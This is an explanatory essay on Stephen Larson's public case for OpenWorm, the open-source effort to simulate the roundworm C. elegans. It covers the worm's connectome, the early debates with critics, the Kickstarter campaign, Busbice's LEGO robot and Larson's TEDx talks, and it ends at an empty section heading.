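# Stephen Larson's public case for OpenWorm: building a worm to test whether we understand brains

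## The worm, the project and its early promises, 2010 to 2012

OpenWorm is an open-source project to simulate the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* in a computer, cell by cell. It began in January 2011, and Stephen Larson, one of its co-founders, has been its coordinator and main public voice. He also heads MetaCell, a software company he founded with two other OpenWorm founders, Giovanni Idili and Matteo Cantarelli. According to the company's page *What we do*, Larson holds a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science from MIT and a doctorate in neuroscience from the University of California, San Diego. *Stephen D. Larson, Ph.D*, his entry in the academic lineage database Neurotree, lists the doctorate under 2012, so he was still a graduate student when he began to promote the project.

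The larger ambition behind the project is whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as it does. Nobody is near doing this for a human being. OpenWorm's *Project Background* argues that anyone who cannot simulate an animal this small will never manage a human brain. By that argument, failure with the worm would be a bad sign for whole brain emulation. It is less clear what success would prove, because there is more than one way to make a simulated worm wriggle.

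### Why this worm

An adult *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long. The hermaphrodite has 959 body cells, 302 of them neurons, and biologists have a name for every one. Sydney Brenner, a biologist in Cambridge, England, settled on the species in the 1960s. He wanted an animal with workable genetics, some interesting behaviour and a nervous system small enough to map completely under an electron microscope, as Emmons (2015) recounts in *The beginning of connectomics*. The fruit fly, with some 100,000 neurons, seemed too complex, and slime moulds had no nervous system. Brenner nearly rejected *C. elegans* too, because the first specimen that his microscopist Nichol Thomson sliced gave poor images. It was a larva in a thick-skinned survival stage, and Brenner had to ask Thomson to try again.

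The mapping took 15 years. John White, who led it, first tried to trace the neurons with a room-sized computer that had 64 kilobytes of memory, but this never worked well enough. White and the technician Eileen Southgate then followed each neuron by hand through stacks of photographic prints, numbering it in coloured ink from slice to slice. No single series of slices covered the whole nervous system, so they pieced the map together from several worms, whose corresponding cells sat in nearly the same places. White and his colleagues published the map in 1986. Biologists now call such a map of neural connections a connectome.

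Published counts of those connections range from under 3,000 to over 20,000, mostly because people count different things. By Emmons's tally, the 1986 map has about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one cell releases a transmitter onto another, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells. The total is about 5,600, or 7,600 with the roughly 2,000 junctions that link neurons to muscles.

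Revisions of the map then raised the numbers. Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, filled gaps that White's team had left. Their version has 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions, a total of 7,283 contacts between neurons, according to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026). Two neurons often touch at several points, so counting linked pairs instead of contacts gives only 2,708 from the same data. The difference is larger in a later reconstruction, for which *Synaptic polarity and sign-balance prediction using gene expression data* (2020) reports 20,589 chemical synapses but 3,638 chemical connections. The Atlantic's *Is This Virtual Worm the First Sign of the Singularity?* (2013), an article about OpenWorm, gives a round figure of 10,000 with no breakdown.

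None of these totals is final. Varshney and colleagues warned that their map lacked synapses in regions where the slicing was sparse, and that gap junctions are hard to spot in electron micrographs.

### What a wiring map leaves out

The main problem for anyone who wanted to simulate the animal was that micrographs of dead tissue do not show what happens when a neuron fires, which a simulation needs to specify. A better count would not have solved this. Some synapses excite the receiving cell and others inhibit it. Varshney and colleagues could not tell which was which from the images, and where their analysis needed the distinction, they made a rough guess from the transmitter genes that each neuron expresses. Direct electrical evidence of which synapses excite and which inhibit was still lacking in 2026, according to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*. The strength of each synapse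 is also missing, and Varshney and colleagues gave every contact equal weight, whatever its apparent size.

For decades, researchers could measure a neuron's electrical properties, such as how much charge its membrane stores and the voltage at which it fires, only by patch clamping, which means placing an electrode on each neuron by hand. A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk puts the practical limit at about three neurons at a time. Neurons also release substances that spread through the surrounding fluid and alter cells with which they share no synapse. Biologists charted these signals as separate networks only after OpenWorm started, for the monoamines in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2016) and for the neuropeptides in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023).

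The importance of this is clearest in crabs and lobsters, which have a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives two stomach rhythms, one in the chamber that grinds food and one in the passage to the gut. Researchers knew the cluster's wiring, but Eve Marder of Brandeis University and others found that when some of these diffusing chemicals are present, a neuron can switch from one rhythm to the other without any change in the wiring.

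Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* reported in 2012 on a dispute over whether mapping the worm's connectome had been worthwhile. Anthony Movshon of New York University had argued in a public debate at Columbia University that the connectome "by itself has not explained anything", since nobody had a comprehensive model of how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University, who had worked on the worm for more than two decades, answered that much of what biologists know about its rapid behaviours came "through and with the connectome".

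The best example on Bargmann's side is the touch reflex. A worm backs away from a poke on the head and moves forward from a touch on the tail. Martin Chalfie used the wiring diagram to predict which neurons carried each response, then killed those neurons with a laser and found that the response disappeared. The work explained a behaviour, but it required both the diagram and the laser, and it dealt only with a quick reflex. Scott Emmons, who mapped the tail of the male worm, told the magazine that slower and more complex behaviours run through networks that nobody can work out this way. Many in the field called a connectome "necessary, but not sufficient", and Larson's project set out to supply what was missing.

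### A tweet and a name

OpenWorm began almost as a joke. On 1 January 2010 Idili, then a software engineer with no background in neuroscience, tweeted at the Whole Brain Catalog, a project that gathered data on mouse brains: "new year's resolution: simulate the whole C.Elegans brain (302 neurons)!" According to The Atlantic, Larson, a founder of the catalogue, asked Idili whether he wanted help and how he meant to do it. In August Larson pitched the idea in a five-minute talk at Ignite San Diego.

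Nothing more happened until January 2011, when Larson put out a call for volunteers for the catalogue. Idili replied that he still wanted to simulate the worm, and brought in Cantarelli. The three held a Skype call, Larson proposed the name OpenWorm, and Timothy Busbice, who had also responded to the call for volunteers, joined as a co-founder. According to OpenWorm's own history, Idili came across CyberElegans on 24 January, a simulated worm that Andrey Palyanov and Sergey Khayrulin had been building in Russia. The two agreed at once to collaborate. Within a month of its founding, the group had a moving body to work from, though it was rigid and Palyanov later replaced it with a soft one.

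Other groups had tried to simulate *C. elegans* before OpenWorm. Around 1997, a group at the University of Oregon planned a full model called NemaSys, with every neuron, every synapse and all the senses. They published papers on pieces of it but never finished. The Perfect *C. elegans* Project in Japan produced an initial report in 1998 and nothing after that. The Virtual *C. elegans* project at Hiroshima University got furthest, around 2004: its simulated worm backed away from a virtual poke on the head. But the Hiroshima researchers did not know the strengths of the connections between neurons, so they used a machine-learning algorithm to find values that would make the worm back away. Values chosen to give a desired result, rather than measured in the animal, are called fitted parameters. Because the Hiroshima model's values were fitted to produce the retreat, the simulation is weak evidence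 of how a real worm retreats.

Other groups, including Jordan Boyle and Netta Cohen at Leeds in 2009, had worked on the body without the brain. Larson and Idili wanted both, partly because of Larson's time at MIT, where he was influenced by Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who directed its computer science and artificial intelligence laboratory. Brooks had argued in a 1990 paper, *Elephants don't play chess*, that an intelligent system needs its representations "grounded in the physical world", so on this view it would be a mistake to build a brain alone.

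*C. elegans* suits that doctrine unusually well because in the laboratory it lives on a dish of agar, a very simple environment to program. Idili's tweet had mentioned only a brain, but the plan now was to simulate a closed loop, in which the nervous system moves a body through the dish and the body's sensations feed back to the nervous system. Christian Grove of Caltech donated a three-dimensional atlas of the worm's anatomy as a starting point.

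### The argument of 2011

Larson's early case for OpenWorm survives in some detail because of a sceptical review, *Whole Brain Emulation*, that Jeff Kaufman posted on LessWrong in 2011. Kaufman wrote that biologists had known the worm's wiring for 25 years and computers had been able to handle 302 neurons for at least as long, so somebody should have simulated the animal by then. Kaufman found only the three abandoned projects, and concluded that human emulation was probably hundreds of years off.

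Larson replied in the comments that OpenWorm had just published a structural model of all 302 neurons in NeuroML, a standard format for describing nerve cells. The model held the shapes of the cells, but the group still had to add the connections and whatever it could find about the cells' electrical behaviour. The next goal was to join the neurons to Palyanov's model of the worm's body. Larson went beyond Brooks's doctrine by proposing to use the body as the "read out" that would show whether the neurons were "doing appropriate things".

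Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist interested in emulation, objected more strongly in emails that appear in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011), Kaufman's blog version of the review. He relayed advice from David Hall, one of the main curators of the worm's anatomical data, that nobody should spend time simulating the worm from the existing datasets. Too little was known about how its neurons and synapses function, including whether many of the synapses were excitatory or inhibitory. Hayworth thought a well-studied piece of mammalian brain, such as the retina, might be far easier to emulate despite its size.

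Larson challenged Hayworth to name any part of a mammalian brain known in a fraction of the detail. The retina had no connectome, and its specialists still disputed its cell types. Genetic changes that took months in a mouse were quick and cheap in a worm. He called the missing signs "known unknowns". A modeller can put in a provisional value now and replace it when somebody measures the real one, and in the meantime the model shows where the gaps are. Larson argued that laboratories were collecting data at cross purposes because they had no simulation to aim at. In another comment, posted as slarson, he said the field was not even seriously trying to develop the methods it needed, and he partly blamed what funders considered to be science.

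This is a good answer to the claim that nobody should start, but a weaker defence of the plan to use the body as a read-out. As long as the values are provisional, a modeller can adjust them until the worm crawls, so its crawling is no evidence that the neurons are right. The Hiroshima group had already shown how easily that happens. Larson's argument depends on the measurements being made, and in 2011 he had methods to point to but very little money.

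David Dalrymple, a young graduate student at MIT, thought the measurements had to come first. In the same LessWrong thread, he compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols removed, leaving only the wires. He made much the same point about OpenWorm's data in 2013. His project, Nemaload, would use optogenetics, a technique for controlling neurons with light, to disturb single neurons in living worms thousands of times and record how the rest responded.

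Dalrymple expected to finish in two to three years and said he would be "Extremely Suprised" (his spelling) if the problem were still open in 2020. Pressed for numbers, he gave a 76% chance of a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system by 8 June 2014, and a 99.8% chance of one by the start of 2020. Other commenters told him this was far too confident, and one pointed out that the chance of civilisation collapsing might by itself be more than the remaining 0.2%. Dalrymple assigned 0.04% to some event that disrupted neuroscience and 0.16% to the worm being too hard to simulate by then. He agreed that he was probably committing the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take.

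Dalrymple was too optimistic. Nemaload had ended by late 2013, and the Asterisk essay still called the problem open in 2025. But the essay attributes the long stall to a lack of data on how living neurons behave, which Dalrymple had also said was missing. Kaufman, the pessimist of the thread, guessed that a worm simulation would take about ten years, which was also too optimistic. Larson gave no year in his replies.

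OpenWorm's release notes give a better idea of its actual pace. By September 2011, the group had a prototype engine that could run two kinds of calculation together. One used the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations that give a neuron's voltage from the flow of ions through channels in its membrane. The other treated soft tissue and fluid as small particles pushing on one another. The group also had a browser in which visitors could rotate the worm's anatomy and look inside.

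For the next release, from October 2011 to April 2012, the group focused on a single muscle cell, MDL08, which is one of 95 in the body wall and receives signals from eight motor neurons. It wanted the cell's electrical activity to drive its contraction, with an algorithm tuning the unknown values to match recordings from real cells. This is a sounder way to fit a model than Hiroshima's, because it matches the behaviour of the part rather than of the whole worm. The group did not complete everything it had planned. It put joining the electrical and physical models of muscle back on its list for May to November 2012, and OpenWorm counts that work among its milestones for the first half of 2013, when it had a conference poster on it.

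## The public case for building a worm, 2013 to mid-2014

In May 2013 the BBC, Popular Science and The Atlantic all ran stories about OpenWorm, bringing its reasoning to readers who had never heard of *C. elegans*. John White, who had led the mapping of the worm's connectome and had recently begun contributing to the project, gave the sharpest statement of that reasoning. He told The Atlantic that researchers can put electrodes into a neural circuit and identify its transmitters, but until they can simulate the whole thing and show that the model behaves like the real one, "I don't think you can say you understand it". A later Longreads feature on OpenWorm traced the same idea to the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand."

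Larson was more modest in the same article. He wrote in an email that the goal was to bring together more of the worm's known biology than anyone had before, and to measure how closely the model predicted the behaviour of living worms. His measurement allowed for degrees of success, whereas White had set a bar for using the word "understand".

The project also claimed, as a slogan, that nobody who fails to build a worm will understand the human brain. Popular Science's *OpenWorm Is An Open-Source Virtual Worm, Accurate In Every Way* (2013) attributed the slogan to the project's creators, and Owano (2013), in *Building a digital life form*, quoted it from the project's website. By May 2014, Next Nature (2014) was quoting it as Larson's own.

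### From a crawling worm to a human brain

Larson gave his reasoning in pieces, to different interviewers. It started from how little anyone knew about even the simplest things a worm does. In February 2014 he told the San Diego public broadcaster KPBS, for *Building A Digital Worm Is Harder (And More Important) Than You Might Think*, that crawling was "still a mystery in terms of what's happening, moment by moment". Nobody knew which neurons were active, exactly when, or how they influenced the muscles. This was a fair account, since The Atlantic had described a new paper as one of very few to follow the sequence of events in live worms after a touch on the head.

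As Larson had argued in 2011, a simulation would expose such gaps because a program needs a value even for what nobody has measured. *OpenWorm* (2014), a journal paper Larson and his colleagues published that November, lists this as one of three reasons to build the model, along with choosing between competing hypotheses and generating predictions that experimenters can test. The paper acknowledges that a perfect simulation of the worm is not feasible.

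Larson told the science site io9 in the spring of 2014 that he favored starting with this worm because "it is important to start where the data are the most complete". The interview is now on Gizmodo as *This Could Be the First Animal to Live Entirely Inside a Computer*. He told KPBS that what researchers learn from a crawling worm applies to humans "because it has the same building blocks", and that understanding biology at that level would let doctors cure diseases in new ways. Business Insider's *The First Multi-Cellular Digital Organism Is About To Be Brought To Life* reported that the founders hoped to learn about Parkinson's and Alzheimer's from simpler equivalents in the worm.

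The claim that modeling a worm would help explain human brains had the most public appeal and the least support. Worm and human neurons share much of their machinery, so a better model of a worm synapse might well apply to people. But an explanation of crawling would describe how particular worm neurons work together, and people do not have those circuits. Steven Cook, a Yale graduate student who worked on the worm's connectome, told The Atlantic that if scientists could not model a worm, he did not know how they could model a human, monkey or cat brain. His narrower point supports trying the worm first, but it gives no reason to expect that success would carry over to people.

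### What failure and success would prove

If the finished model does not behave like a worm, something is missing or wrong, but the failure does not show what. It could be the signs of the synapses, the neuron equations, the diffusing chemicals or the physics of the body. Modellers can sometimes predict a failure and its cause. A real worm changes its speed when it finds food, through a circuit that uses dopamine, and *OpenWorm* predicts that the model will not do so because it contains no dopamine. If a simulated worm simply fails to turn, modellers have no such clue to the cause. The group partly addressed this problem by making its software modular, so that a researcher could swap one model of a neuron for another, keep everything else the same and see what changed.

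Success is harder to interpret, because a model can succeed for bad reasons, as OpenWorm's own background page explains. A crawling worm bends in roughly a sine wave, so a programmer can make a virtual worm crawl by giving it a sine function. This stops working when the worm has to turn. The programmer adds a patch for turning, then another for the next behaviour, and ends up with "a series of hacks". Some years later, Larson acknowledged in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson* that simple neural networks have the same weakness, since one that produces forward crawling needs retraining before it can produce backward crawling.

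Building the worm from its cells makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because so many of the cells' properties had not been measured. OpenWorm planned to find the missing values by optimisation, in which a computer generates many versions of the model with slightly different values, keeps those that score best on some test, varies them again and repeats. The background page describes this as a way to turn a lack of data into a brute-force computing problem. But with enough adjustable values, many different models will pass the same test, and most will be wrong about the animal.

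So a test's value as evidence depends on whether the modellers tuned the model against it. The plan in OpenWorm's description of its modelling approach gets this right. The team would tune a motor neuron's values against recordings of calcium in real motor neurons, where calcium levels track activity. It would then compare the simulated worm's movement with a database of real worms filmed by the Schafer lab. If a worm tuned only on its neurons crawled correctly, that would be evidence that the modelled neurons were right, as long as the team did not then adjust them to improve the crawling.

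*OpenWorm* takes a similar line, though not consistently. It calls a model that behaves identically to the animal "necessary, but not sufficient", since a model without biology would have no variables that biologists could compare with their laboratory measurements. Yet it also argues that the function of a nervous system is roughly to produce behaviour, so a model that reproduces the behaviour has captured what matters even if it leaves some processes out. This second argument would also accept a model tuned to imitate the behaviour without the underlying biology, so it is safe only if there are separate grounds for trusting the model's parts.

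The Schafer database was also a limited test, because it contained only worms browsing on a layer of bacteria. Its mutant strains could provide a better one, because a model given a mutant's defect should move like the mutant without further tuning. The paper also discusses an even harder test, which the computer scientist David Harel proposed and based on the Turing test. An expert chooses the conditions and measurements, receives unlabelled results from a real worm and a simulated one, and tries to tell them apart. The expert would quickly expose a simulated worm tuned to do one thing by picking an experiment the modellers had not prepared for. OpenWorm offered technical help to any group that wanted to run the test, but did not plan to run it itself.

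### How much biology is enough

To explain the choices this involved, Larson asked The Atlantic's readers to imagine a graph. The horizontal axis is biological realism, or how closely the model's parts work like the cells they represent. The vertical axis is behavioural realism, or whether the model wiggles, responds to chemicals and tries to reproduce as a worm does.

An animator's computer-generated worm could score high on the vertical axis and zero on the horizontal. A simulation of every atom would be at the far right, but no computer could run it and no experiment could supply the data. OpenWorm had to settle somewhere in between, and Larson admitted that "we don't know how far you have to go to the right" to get a given distance up.

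The team's choice of neuron model shows the difficulty. OpenWorm used Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which in outline look like this:

C dV/dt = I − Σ gₖ(V − Eₖ)

Here V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current coming in. The sum runs over the kinds of ion channel in the membrane. Each kind has a voltage Eₖ at which its current stops and a conductance gₖ, which measures how easily current passes. The conductance changes with the membrane voltage. The modeller has to decide which channels a cell has and how large their conductances can get. With five kinds of channel in each of 302 neurons, the modeller would have to measure or guess 1,510 maximum conductances.

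A model simpler than Hodgkin-Huxley might do as well. If crawling depends only on when each neuron is active and how strongly, a modeller could replace the ion channels with a rule that turns input into output. Or Hodgkin-Huxley might be too simple. Its most basic form gives the whole cell a single voltage, but in a pair of worm neurons called RIA, calcium signals in separate parts of the same cell encode head movement. A model that treats RIA as one compartment loses this. *OpenWorm* gives this example and adds that the same may not be true of every neuron. The group therefore split its neurons into many compartments, but in November 2014 its network still lacked realistic conductance values.

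John Hurliman, a developer on the project, accepted such compromises. Anyone who is not simulating quarks and gluons is "going to be glossing over some detail", he said in remarks that Boing Boing (2013) reprinted, so modellers should choose a sensible abstraction and measure the result. That is reasonable engineering, and *OpenWorm* made Larson's unknown into a research aim, to find out roughly how the range of behaviours grows as the biology becomes more realistic. But it causes a problem for White's standard, because the builders of a failed model can always say that they didn't include enough biological detail. Without some idea of how much should be enough, nobody can tell whether a model failed because its builders didn't understand the worm or because they stopped too early.

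The Economist reported in May 2014, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *Giving A Whole New Meaning To "Computer Worm"* (2014), that Larson's idea was to model the biochemistry of every cell and the interactions between cells. Movement and all the animal's other behaviour should then emerge by themselves. In 2014 there was no simulated worm on which to test this prediction that enough biological realism would produce the behaviour.

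### Data from dead worms

David Dalrymple, who was still working on Nemaload, repeated his objection in The Atlantic. He pointed out that OpenWorm's anatomical data came from dead worms and could not show how much each connection mattered. He believed that the experiments that could supply the missing data had become possible only in the previous year or two. His criticism was friendly, and he had contributed to OpenWorm himself. He hoped the two projects would "meet in the middle" and save each other a couple of years.

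A year later, Larson discussed the same gap with io9. He said electrode recordings were much harder to make in worms than in mice and rats, so there was less data. But researchers were now using optical imaging to watch worm neurons and lasers to control them, and he expected these methods to catch up with 50 years of work on rodents. In the meantime, "clever tricks from computer science" could fill some of the gaps.

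Larson was right that the methods were arriving. According to OpenWorm's history, a team from MIT announced a technique for viewing all of the worm's neurons at once on 18 May 2014. But Larson had conceded Dalrymple's point and disagreed only about whether to wait. The clever tricks, if they meant optimisation, would only add more fitted values to the model. Nemaload, which was meant to collect some of the data from living worms, no longer existed.

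### The wiggle

Larson promised much less than a whole animal in the near future. The first goal was still the closed loop between nervous system, body and surroundings. He told io9 that digestion, reproduction and the other internal functions could be left for later. KPBS reported that he often said "we have to crawl before we can walk", a line that was also on the project's website.

In May 2013 the group had a demonstration of five muscle segments swimming in water. Owano reported that one of the group's developers thought a curious programmer would be able to run the software and watch the worm's whole muscular shell swim in another three to five months. In December the team released a video of a complete body wriggling through simulated fluid. It showed a third of a second of movement, which had taken 72 hours to compute.

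BBC's *Artificial worm starts to wriggle* reported that the virtual worm was now "wriggling like the real thing" and quoted Hurliman saying that its movement closely resembled published accounts of how *C. elegans* swims. It left out the first half of his sentence, quoted in Gizmodo's *Researchers simulate a worm's internal muscle sensations with code*, where he said that the setup "just has a hardcoded algorithm driving the muscles". A programmer had written the pattern of contractions, and no neurons were involved. The BBC did say that connecting a simulated brain was the next step. Giovanni Idili, Larson's co-founder, said that the simulation did not look like the real worm yet because this was only a first test of the engine that moved the body.

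Larson was also cautious. He told Vice, "I don't want to get ahead of myself with scientific claims of accuracy yet", and put version 1.0 of the combined nerve and body model "a few years off". He told io9 that the wiggle was an "extremely simple behavior" but exciting as a proof of concept, since the team now had a body on which it could eventually test a brain. That assessment was about right. The video showed that the physics software could turn muscle contractions into plausible swimming, which is useful, but it could not show how a worm's nervous system produces those contractions.

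### Kickstarter, and a question on LessWrong

On 19 April 2014 OpenWorm began a campaign on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, with a target of $120,000. It offered backers an online course called the OpenWorm Academy and WormSim, a version of the model that would run in a web browser and was due in a year. "Think Sim City or Google Earth, but for worms", Larson said in the campaign video. According to Boing Boing (2014), most of the money would pay for core engineering and the rest for administration and teaching.

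OpenWorm made bolder claims in its campaign text than Larson did in interviews, telling backers that their WormSim "will get smarter as our model gets better and closer to the real one". The simulated body still had no nervous system attached, so getting smarter depended on work the group had not yet done.

The Kickstarter campaign nearly fell short. Larson (2014), in *Last 2 days for OpenWorm Kickstarter*, told the project's mailing list that about 540 people had pledged $65,000 with three days left. About 200 of them specifically wanted WormSim. He was pleased that the backers included neuroscientists from the Allen Institute and the Human Brain Project, along with many *C. elegans* researchers. Gleeson (2014), a neuroscientist on the team, wrote in the email *Very nearly there* that the campaign still needed just over $6,000 two hours before the deadline on 19 May. It closed at $121,076.

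Eleven hours before the campaign ended, a LessWrong user who had pledged $250 asked whether to give much more. The post, *OpenWorm and differential technological development* (2014), discussed whether donors can make the future safer by speeding up some technologies so that they arrive before others. It drew on the economist Robin Hanson, who divided the requirements for whole brain emulation into computing power, brain scanning and cell modelling, and wanted more research on cell modelling. One commenter favoured getting good cell models early because they would have to run on weaker computers, so emulation would arrive gradually and not as a shock.

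Larson replied, disclosing that he was the project's coordinator. He agreed that cell modelling had been neglected, and said OpenWorm would help because it was modelling a complete organism with very few cells. He thought the discussion had overlooked medicine, where advanced cell models could give people "a debugger and an editor for biology". He also argued that somebody was going to do this work, and that if the public did not fund it, private owners probably would, and would keep the results. OpenWorm put everything on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and Larson preferred power to be distributed "as a bulwark against tyranny".

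The original poster was worried instead that research on emulation might help people build "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows techniques from the brain without copying any actual person, and which might be very capable and not share human values. Larson had asked him to spell out his concern, but did not reply once he had. Larson's point about openness does not address this concern. Publishing the code stops a few owners from monopolising a technology, but it also spreads any danger that lies in the technology itself.

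Other commenters disagreed about how serious this was. One thought the fear of a sudden superintelligence came from films, and added that nobody could teach a machine to recognise suffering without the kind of neurobiology that cell simulation would advance. Another was nervous about favouring emulation at all, because it might speed up other kinds of AI, and thought donors could find causes whose benefits more clearly outweighed their risks. A third doubted that anyone could forecast consequences a hundred years away. The commenters mostly argued about what good cell models would do to the world, and hardly discussed whether a group of volunteers with $120,000 could produce them.

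## The robot, the TEDx talks and the crawling model, late 2014 to 2018

In late 2014 OpenWorm was in the news for a LEGO robot that had never been part of its plan. Timothy Busbice, a co-founder, had connected a simulated worm nervous system to a LEGO Mindstorms EV3, a toy robot with wheels and sensors. In a chapter of O'Reilly Media's *BioCoder #5* (2014), published that October, he asked whether a brain's wiring is enough to produce behaviour without the biology inside its cells. For simpler animals, he wrote, the answer was "a resounding yes". Some later accounts date the robot to 2015.

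### A worm on wheels

Busbice wrote one small program and ran 302 copies of it, each standing for a named neuron. He later described the design on the blog Connectomic AI (2022). When a neuron fired, its program sent a number to every neuron it connected to. The number was the count of synapses between the two, so a neuron with three synapses onto another sent it a 3. If the sending neuron used GABA, a transmitter that usually inhibits, the number was negative. Each copy added up what it received, and fired if

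Σ sᵢnᵢⱼ > θ

The sum runs over the messages that neuron j has received since its last reset, nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron i to neuron j, and sᵢ is −1 if i uses GABA and +1 otherwise. The threshold θ was the same for all 302 neurons. A neuron's total reset to zero when it fired, or when 200 milliseconds passed without a message.

The robot's sonar stimulated the neurons that sense a touch on the nose, sound stimulated the ones that sense food, and touch sensors stimulated the ones that sense touches to the body. Busbice added up the signals to the muscles on each side of the worm and used the totals to set the speed of the wheels. The robot drove up to a wall, stopped, backed away and went off in another direction, although nobody had programmed that sequence.

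Busbice also reported that removing particular neurons had effects similar to those in worms that had lost the same cells. That would be better evidence than the robot's retreat from the wall, but his post gives no measurements. The wheels made the task easier. A real worm reverses by sending its bends from tail to head instead of from head to tail, and Busbice's totals discard the order in which the muscles contract. So the robot's retreat depended partly on his rule for turning totals into wheel speeds. Finding out how much the worm's wiring contributed would require running the same robot with its connections shuffled.

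Busbice called the experiment "purely Connectomics" and listed what he had left out, including neuropeptides, ion channels, the length of the neurons and the difference between chemical synapses and gap junctions. His approach conflicted with OpenWorm's main effort, which was building neurons from Hodgkin-Huxley equations. If his "resounding yes" was right, most of that detail was unnecessary.

The robot did encourage some people in the field. Markert, who works on the worm's connectome, wrote in his essay *Ghost in the Shell* that biologists still had no idea how the worm's nervous system operates as a whole, and that Busbice's robot gave him hope.

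### "Only 20 to 30%"

The headlines went much further. IFLScience published *Scientists Put A Worm's Mind Into A Robot's Body* (2014) on 14 December. Two days later, Steadman (2014) introduced the robot to New Statesman readers with the question "What is life?" in *Is a worm's brain in a Lego robot alive, or just creepy?* CNN's headline in January, which Snapzu Science (2015) reposted, was "Scientists upload a worm's mind into a Lego robot". Even the Neuroscience Information Framework, at Larson's old university, wished in a friendly post that the coverage sounded "a little more like science and less like science fiction".

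Larson was much more restrained in the CNN article, which also ran in the Las Vegas Review-Journal as *Lego robot controlled by a worm's mind*. He said the model had the right number of neurons, connected "in roughly the same way that the animal has", but that it left a lot out and rested on many assumptions. He said the project was "only 20 to 30%" of the way to its goal. The work had not yet gone through peer review. He added that a rigid robot on wheels "still falls short of reproducing the anatomy of the worm". Although CNN called the robot the project's first major breakthrough, Larson described it as a "left-field suggestion" from a contributor who had reused the project's material, and said the attention was a surprise.

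Larson's figure of 20 to 30 per cent is best read as a way of saying that the project was not close to its goal. He did not say what he was measuring, and it is hard to see how he could have. In the same interview, CNN reported that the team had narrowed its work to about a third of the worm's neurons, the ones most likely to produce visible behaviour. People still repeated the figure as if it were a measurement. NC JOLT's *One Small Wiggle For A Worm, One Giant Leap For Mankind* (2015), a law journal's blog post, quoted it a week later.

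On Christmas Day 2014, Jeff Kaufman, who had reviewed worm simulations in 2011, replied to the headlines in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*. He repeated the old objection that nobody could measure the strengths of the connections, or the neurons' thresholds, in a real worm. He added that worms learn. A worm can learn that a certain temperature means food and then seek it out without growing new neurons or connections, so the strengths of its existing connections must change. Every existing simulation kept those strengths fixed. Finally, nobody had taken the values from an individual worm, so nobody could claim to have uploaded a particular one.

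Busbice weighted the connections by synapse count, and assumed that GABA connections inhibit and all others excite. Kaufman had wrongly guessed that Busbice set every connection to plus or minus one, and wondered how he knew which were positive and which were negative. The claim of an upload still fails, because synapse counts do not measure synapse strength.

Kaufman also proposed a test: training one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and a second group in the opposite way, then scanning and simulating both. It would be good progress if each simulated worm responded as its original did, and the simulated worms should also be able to learn. This is a good test of uploading, but it requires more than OpenWorm was attempting. Larson wanted a model of a typical worm, which could explain crawling without containing any one animal's memories.

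### Vienna and Bangalore

Larson also made his case in two TEDx talks, in Vienna and Bangalore. At least one was online by 4 December 2014, when the Neuroscience Information Framework linked to it. The Vienna talk was out by June 2015 and the Bangalore talk by May 2017.

The Vienna talk, *Digital biology and open science -- the coming revolution*, is about life in general. Larson said that the work of "complex interacting molecular machines", as precise as a watch but powered by physics and chemistry, seems to separate living things from dead ones. Even love, he said, consists of "complex but specific and knowable events" in the body. Trained as an engineer, he found the machines unsettling because people had not built them and could not explain them. "I kind of hate this," he told the audience. He suggested that life may follow good engineering principles that are still undiscovered, and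 that people could use them to solve other problems.

The other half of the title, open science, referred to how OpenWorm worked. *The OpenWorm Project* (Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues, 2015) described the project as publishing its code, data and documentation as it produced them.

In the talk, Larson said that the machinery of a cell looked like the work of "an engineer a million times smarter than me". Luskin (2015), in *Biologist in TEDx Talk*, transcribed much of the talk's opening and used it to support intelligent design, the view that a designer explains life's complexity better than unguided evolution does. Larson had probably not expected this use of his talk. Luskin conceded that Larson was probably not on his side, but thought this made the descriptions "all the more striking".

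Larson had already ruled out this reading. He told the audience that he did not literally mean aliens, that "life evolved on the planet over billions of years", and that the results of evolution confuse engineers. Luskin quoted this and treated it as a disclaimer, but it is the main point of the passage. Engineers being unable to explain how a cell works is not evidence about where cells came from.

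OpenWorm lists the Bangalore talk as *A worm is our best bet to unlock the secrets of the brain*. "Best bet" is a fair summary of the argument Larson had been making since 2011, that researchers should start with the animal they know most about. The best bet is better than the alternatives but may still not be enough. In October 2020 TEDx Shorts released a nine-minute version under a more ambitious title, *What a worm can tell us about consciousness*.

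### The cells as animator

TED's *The fascinatingly complex feat of trying to build a virtual worm* (May 2017) includes Larson's best short description of the goal: "Think of it like a Pixar character, except not scripted." He added, "We want the cells to be the animator." TED also wrote that the team had chosen behavioural over biological realism, which is nearly the opposite of Larson's aim, since he wanted the behaviour to come from the cells.

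The model was a long way from that. Its neurons could signal, but Larson described them as "very low resolution". Six years after the project started, the neuron team and the body team had "only recently" begun to run experiments together.

TED summarised three objections from unnamed critics: the worm offered no new understanding of how neurons produce behaviour, it would always be a simulation without the basic molecular building blocks of life, and its connectome came from a dead, sliced-up worm. The first was the most serious, because by 2017 the project had produced software and a good deal of publicity but no explanation of anything a worm does. The second was a weak objection to a project that set out to build a simulation. The third was Dalrymple's, and Larson had long accepted it.

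The article responded with Larson's view that a living system is one that can sustain itself. TED concluded that molecular accuracy mattered less than whether the worm could feed itself or back away from harm. This does not answer the first objection, though it may be a reasonable view of life, because the Hiroshima worm had backed away from a virtual poke without explaining how real worms do it. The team's next goal was a simulated worm that would retreat from a tap on the nose, which TED nevertheless thought would be a first.

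### Aircraft, and a sweet spot

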